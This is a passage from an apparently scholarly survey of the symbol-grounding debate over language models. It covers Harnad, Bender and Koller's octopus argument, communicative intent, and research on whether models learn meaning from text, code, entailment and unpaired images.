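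In a blog post about the final version of their paper, which appeared in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone might be enough for grounding in some restricted domains. A model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the positions on the board. If they are right about rewards for accuracy, Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply to most current chatbots. One reader, Wojciech Kryszak, commented that engineers also tune the simple controllers that keep machines at a set temperature or speed, and asked what the difference was. Coelho Mollo and Millière write in the post that a good theory should separate real content from mere correlation, but they leave open which theory would do this for neural networks.

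Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, had already rejected the proposal, though he admits he had only skimmed the first version. He argues that vectors are still symbols, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier exemption for neural networks. He also insists that connecting a word to its referent means being able to recognise and handle the thing, an ability that a chatbot cannot learn by being rewarded for true sentences.

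Much of this dispute is about what people can learn from one another. Coelho Mollo and Millière, like Cappelen and Dever, see a language model as one more link in the chain that lets people talk about things they have never been near, such as enriched uranium. Harnad accepts that people learn many words this way, but says they can do so only because they have grounded other words themselves. Turing had cited Helen Keller to show that a learner can do without eyes, but Harnad points out that she still had touch. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model differs substantially from people because it depends entirely on others' experience.

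Harnad's dictionary example shows that a learner who has only symbols cannot find out what they stand for. It does not settle whether the learner's words might refer to those things anyway, as externalists would argue.

### Explaining ChatGPT's success

Harnad wrote *Language Writ Large* mostly as a conversation with GPT-4, in which he told it that it had no grounding at all. GPT-4 can explain things to people, as a dictionary does, but its explanations mean nothing to it. He kept this view in the journal version, *Language writ large* (2025).

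Harnad was nonetheless surprised by how much ChatGPT could do, and he admits that nobody understands how it does it. His hunches concern regularities that may appear only in enormous amounts of text. Single words don't look like what they stand for, but the overall pattern of what people say and don't say might resemble the world in some way that a model can detect. He also notes that when people learn to sort things into categories, members of the same category come to look more alike and members of different categories less alike. Neural networks show a similar change in their internal representations, and Harnad wonders whether this partly makes up for a model's lack of senses.

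Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it, because they work with text whose authors have already connected their words to the world. A model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, and when it produces that sentence, a human reader interprets it as being about Paris.

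They set this out in a mathematical diagram with two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. The person either consults reliable texts and interprets them, or asks a model and interprets its output. The model's answer is sound if the texts would support every claim it yields, which they write as P<sub>AI</sub>(h) ⊆ P<sub>human</sub>(h), where h is the situation of the person asking. They apply this to Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy that the airline's documents did not contain. Even if the chatbot had also stated the real policy, its answer would be unsound because the documents did not support the invented one.

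This clearly defines one kind of error, but it does not establish that models lack grounding. The diagram has an arrow for direct experience from people to the world, and Floridi and colleagues simply do not give the model one. They treat camera images and a robot's sensor readings as the same kind of content as text, so adding them makes no difference. A sceptic could reply that human eyes also deliver signals that the brain has to process. Floridi and colleagues think human perception is different because people experience the world, but they acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether a sufficiently capable robot could achieve grounding.

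Harnad, whose phrase about parasitism they borrow, also finds the arrow inadequate. He calls it "a pale abstraction of what real grounding requires" because it leaves out the ability to act, which he thinks a robot could supply. Some systems have begun to move in that direction. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from language, images and the robot's own movements together. These systems are closer than any chatbot to the machine Harnad described in 1990, but they are still a long way from passing his test.

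## What Bender and Koller added: communicative intent and the training signal

Searle and Harnad wrote about symbols and what they stand for. Bender and Koller also consider what people want to achieve by using them. Someone may speak to pass on a fact, to get a window opened or just for company. Bender and Koller call this purpose the speaker's communicative intent. It concerns something outside language, though that can be as abstract as a bank account or an imaginary world.

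### Expressions, intents and conventional meanings

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains every pair (e, i) in which people can use e to evoke i. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. An expression can appear in many pairs. "It's cold in here", for example, may be a remark about the heating or a request to close the window. Bender's slides for *Neural language models*, a 2023 University of Washington course, therefore specify that a listener recovers the intent "in a context".

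Conventional meaning is a separate relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with its standing meaning s, the part of its meaning that stays the same in every context. "It's cold in here" has the same standing meaning whether the speaker is making a remark or a request. Linguists disagree about what standing meanings are. Bender and Koller assume only that each has an interpretation, such as a way to check whether a sentence is true in some model of the world. They credit the distinction between conventional meaning and intent to the philosophers W. V. Quine and Paul Grice.

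Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark: "Never ask two China trips to the same party." By convention, a China trip is a journey, and nobody can invite a journey to a party. A listener who assumes the advice is sensible will look for something connected with China trips that one could invite, most obviously people who have just come back from China. The listener may even guess the reason for the advice, which is that two such guests would talk about nothing else. To reach this interpretation, the listener has to combine the phrase's conventional meaning with what they know about parties and the speaker.

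### Why A can make sense of O's replies

A does the same when she reads "Cool idea, great job!" She knows what the words conventionally mean and believes that B sent them after receiving her instructions for the catapult. She reasonably concludes that B admires the catapult, but the octopus wrote the message.

Searle and Harnad had already said that observers supply the meaning of a machine's output. Bender and Koller explain why observers do this so readily. Following Clark and the linguist Michael Reddy, they hold that listeners always have to work out what a speaker intends, even when both are human. A uses this ordinary skill when she reads a reply and cannot easily switch it off, so her satisfaction with the reply is poor evidence that its sender meant anything by it.

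Bender and Koller, however, count socialising as a communicative intent, and O starts writing to A because it is lonely. When O sends small talk, it arguably does intend something, and A is right to take the message as friendly. O still cannot intend anything about coconuts. The story cannot settle whether a language model has intents of any kind, because O is an animal with motives of its own.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, put numbers on how much a listener depends on context. They divide the uncertainty that remains about a speaker's meaning, once someone has only the utterance, into two parts:

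H(meaning | utterance) = H(meaning | utterance, context) + I(meaning; context | utterance)

H measures uncertainty. The first term on the right is what stays unclear even to a listener who knows the context, and the second is what the context would clear up. If there are n possible meanings, nobody who has only the utterance can identify the right one with a probability above

1 − (H(meaning | utterance) − h) / log(n − 1)

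where h is a correction of at most one bit. Cheng and Cotterell tested this on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun that is clear from the situation, and they did so in a fifth of these lines. The task was to name the pronoun from a language model's internal representation of the line. The formula gives a ceiling of about 93 per cent. A simple rule, which copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I", gets 85 per cent, and the models did little better.

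This supports Bender and Koller's view that intent depends heavily on context. It supports their claim about learning less strongly, because a native speaker who saw the same lines one at a time would face the same limit. A chatbot also usually has access to the earlier conversation, which Cheng and Cotterell count as part of the context.

### Java without outputs, photographs without captions

Bender and Koller also add a focus on the training signal, the information a system receives while it learns. They illustrate it with two examples more tightly controlled than the octopus.

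In one of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. It gets only the code, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. Researchers then give it a program and ask what the program will produce. Bender and Koller chose a programming language because its expressions depend much less on context than those of English. They can treat a program's meaning as a function from inputs to outputs, neither of which is in the training data.

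In the other, a system trains on English text and on a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It then has to answer questions about a new photograph, such as "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Unlike O, this system has trained on many pictures of dogs, and it lacks only the link between the dogs and the word.

Bender and Koller call both tests "ridiculous", since nobody could fairly expect a system to pass them after such training. They argue that the tests are unfair because the data lack the relation the system is supposed to learn.

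Bender and Koller find a similar pattern in research on children. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a short time with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. Toddlers learned a new word from someone attending to the same object as they were, but not from a voice behind a screen. This is good evidence that children need interaction, though a machine might learn in ways that children cannot.

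### What Bender and Koller concede

Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that check whether other code gives the right result. A test might state that a function should return 8 when its inputs are 2 and 6. Bender and Koller agree that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from such tests, but say that its developer would have to equip it to identify and interpret them. Michael disputes this in *To Dissect an Octopus*. When a model has read the start of a test, the next item it has to predict is usually the function's output. Predicting the text is then the same task as working out the result, and nobody has to tell the model that it is looking at a test.

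Bender and Koller also accept that a system might learn some aspects of meaning from human-annotated data, such as pairs of sentences labeled for whether one follows from the other. They regard the labels as information beyond form.

Translation is the most awkward case for Bender and Koller. By 2018, researchers had built systems that learned to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller write that if such systems became as accurate as systems trained on translated examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. That is possible, but then a success they had named as a potential counterexample would not count against them.

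### Training that goes beyond text

Today's leading models fall outside Bender and Koller's definition because they also learn from images, from people's ratings of their answers and from the results of running code they have written. Running code provides the inputs and outputs that are missing from the Java example. Cheng and Cotterell note that ratings carry information about whether communication succeeded, which raw text does not. Bender and Koller suggested in 2020 that photographs and records of successful conversations could help ground a model's language.

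In *polly wants a better argument*, the blogger segyges thinks this means defenders must either limit the argument to systems that predict strings, so that it no longer applies to the leading models, or go beyond its premises by using it against those models anyway. Segyges adds that current models do seem to have access to the meaning of Java, and that one could take this as support for the view that meaning requires grounding.

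Bender and Koller have kept to their position. In her 2023 course slides, Bender recommends tasks that ground language in reality or interaction, and acknowledges that models trained on them "don't have to learn from form alone". In her University of Washington talk slides, she summarises the octopus as a learner that acquires only patterns in form (2025) and describes language models, "GPT-3 et al", as systems whose only input is form (2026). The description of language models is accurate for GPT-3 but not for the chatbots most people now use.

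Koller's group at Saarland University still refers readers to the octopus paper for its thoughts on learning meaning from text. In a talk abstract, *LLMs for language and reasoning*, Koller (2026) promises arguments that the way language models are trained cannot, in principle, lead to human-level understanding, which is a higher bar than learning some meaning. The 2020 argument is not enough to support this claim, because it assumes that the training data contain only form. For a model that learns from images and executed code, the claim would also require showing that these signals leave out something essential.

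### Learning what programs mean

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) turned the concession about unit tests into a mathematical problem. Their learner can query whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is the kind of information a unit test provides. It must represent each expression so that a second program can determine from two representations whether the expressions are equal in any given context.

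The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. To represent an expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one with the same value. It stops at the same string for "2+6" and "8", so it gives them the same representation.

It can fail if values change with context. Merrill and colleagues describe programs that check whether a number n is smaller than a secret number M, which may be infinite. Suppose M is infinite, so the check is always true, and the learner has asked about values of n up to 1,000. It would have received the same answers if M were 1,001, but the check would then be false for every n from 1,001 upwards. However many questions the learner asks before it stops, some finite M will fit all the answers.

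The proof requires the learner to be right about every number, however large. If it only had to handle numbers up to a trillion, it could find M with about 40 questions, each halving the range. Someone who could run the programs would face the same obstacle, since no finite number of runs could rule out a larger M. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, though they expect it to be harder to learn than code.

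Jin and Rinard (2023) report a more encouraging result in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They generated 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the five grids that the program turned them into. The model learned only to predict the next item in this text. After training, it wrote a correct program 92 per cent of the time when given new pairs of grids.

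Jin and Rinard then looked for signs that the model kept track of the robot. They trained small networks, called probes, to read the robot's position and direction, and whether an obstacle blocked its way, from the model's internal states after each command. The probes recovered much of this information, though the training text never showed these intermediate situations. To check that the probes weren't working everything out from a stored list of commands, Jin and Rinard swapped the commands' meanings, so that "turn right", for example, meant "move forward", and trained new probes. The score of one type of probe fell from 79 to 67 per cent, which suggests that the model's states reflected the commands' original meanings.

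This differs from Bender and Koller's Java case because the training text included the inputs and outputs. It does count against their remark about unit tests, since nobody equipped the model to interpret the grids. But the grids came before every program in the same layout, which is much tidier than real code.

### What authors' intentions leave in a text

Communicative intent can also help a learner. People usually try to say things that are true and worth saying, and this affects which sentences they put together. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) uses this to show how one could work out from a perfect predictor of text which sentences follow from which.

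Their simplest version assumes speakers who pick at random among the sentences they believe. Let x be "I have two cats" and y be "I have a cat". Everyone who believes x also believes y, so after saying x they are as likely to say y as to repeat x. If y did not follow from x, some speakers would believe x without believing y, and the sequence xy would be rarer than xx. So x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), where p is the probability of a text. Real people do not talk like this. Merrill and colleagues therefore proved a similar result for speakers who follow Grice's principles, and try to be informative without wasting words:

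p(xy) / p(x, end) = p(yy) / p(y, end)

Here "end" means that the text stops. Estimating these probabilities by counting would take about ten billion sentences if x and y have four words each, and ten million times as many if they have ten words each. A language model might need fewer, because it can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. The theory predicts that people avoid stating what already follows from their last sentence, so models should give such sentences a lower probability than others. On general collections of sentence pairs, the models gave them a higher probability, and the test detected entailment well above chance only when its direction was reversed. People turn out to repeat themselves far more than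 the theory predicts, partly to explain things.

Bender and Koller treated entailment labels as information beyond form, but raw text evidently contains some of that information already. Entailment still only relates sentences to other sentences. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes inferential semantics from referential semantics, which connects words to things. These results concern inferential semantics and leave open whether a model has referential semantics.

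### Matching words to photographs

Work on images comes closer to that connection. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, converge on a shared representation of reality. If so, a system might be able to match words to pictures by comparing the relations among the words with the relations among the pictures.

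Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with separate vision and language models. They searched for the pairing that made the two patterns of similarity agree best, without using any captioned images. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, report that the method correctly matched as many as all ten categories in a small test. A classifier built on it labelled 51 per cent of images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

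This is nearly the photograph case, and the results are much better than we would expect if unpaired data contained no information about the link. But sorting pictures into ten categories is much easier than counting jumping dogs. Schnaus and colleagues also looked for sets of categories that were especially likely to match.

The shared structure may be too coarse for harder questions. The original test of the hypothesis used 1,024 pairs of images and captions, and checked whether an item had the same nearest neighbours among the images as among the texts. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that with more data the agreement collapses unless the number of neighbours counted grows in proportion. Better language models and richer captions did not produce a detailed match either. Text and image models may both place dogs closer to cats than to lorries, but a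 learner could not use this to work out which of two similar dogs a sentence describes.

### The simplest explanation of the messages

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, gives a general reason to expect more from O. He compares O to early astronomers, who watched the sky for centuries without knowing what moved the planets. Many theories fitted their observations, and a preference for simple ones helped them choose. O could likewise consider every possible theory of life above the water and settle on the simplest one that explains the messages. Guerzhoy thinks Bender and Koller were wrong about arithmetic because they overlooked how such preferences could help a model infer what the world that produced its data is like.

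Arithmetic suits his argument well. Numbers are largely defined by their relations to one another, so a learner that has found the right structure may have found nearly all there is to know about them. Bender and Koller allow communicative intents to be about abstract things, which makes their general claim hardest to defend here. Coconuts are different because even if O might infer that a coconut is a round, edible thing that grows on trees and makes good ammunition, "round", "tree" and "edible" are also just words on the cable, whereas astronomers could see the planets their theories were about.

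Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, cautions that a resemblance between a model's internal states and the world is not enough to show that the model represents the world. For example, researchers have found that BERT's internal states for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. Williams points out that such resemblances are easy to find and may be accidental, or may reflect only how people use the words. He argues that a resemblance can amount to representation only if the system uses it and this use explains how the system succeeds at a task. A rat's brain, for instance, contains cells whose connections mirror the layout of its surroundings, and many scientists think the rat uses this map to plan its routes. Williams thinks language models might meet this condition too.

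Even so, structure could make the remaining step very short. Michael imagines that O has worked out from the messages how every colour word ranks on three scales (light to dark, warm to cool and vivid to dull) without knowing what any of these words mean. When O comes ashore, A shows it examples of light, warm and vivid colours. O can now pick out lavender, which A has never shown it. Michael concludes that O learned the meaning of "lavender" partly under water. Bender accepted a version of this in the conference discussion, saying that "as soon as you can get a toe hold somewhere" the patterns in language can take a learner a long way. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation in which 21 known links between words and images were enough to match two new words to two new images about 80 per cent of the time.

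Links like these would give O conventional meanings. To recover A's intents, O would also have to work out what she knows and wants, as a listener does with the China trips. The cable carries some evidence of this too, since B's replies show how B understood A, and A's next message often shows whether B understood correctly.
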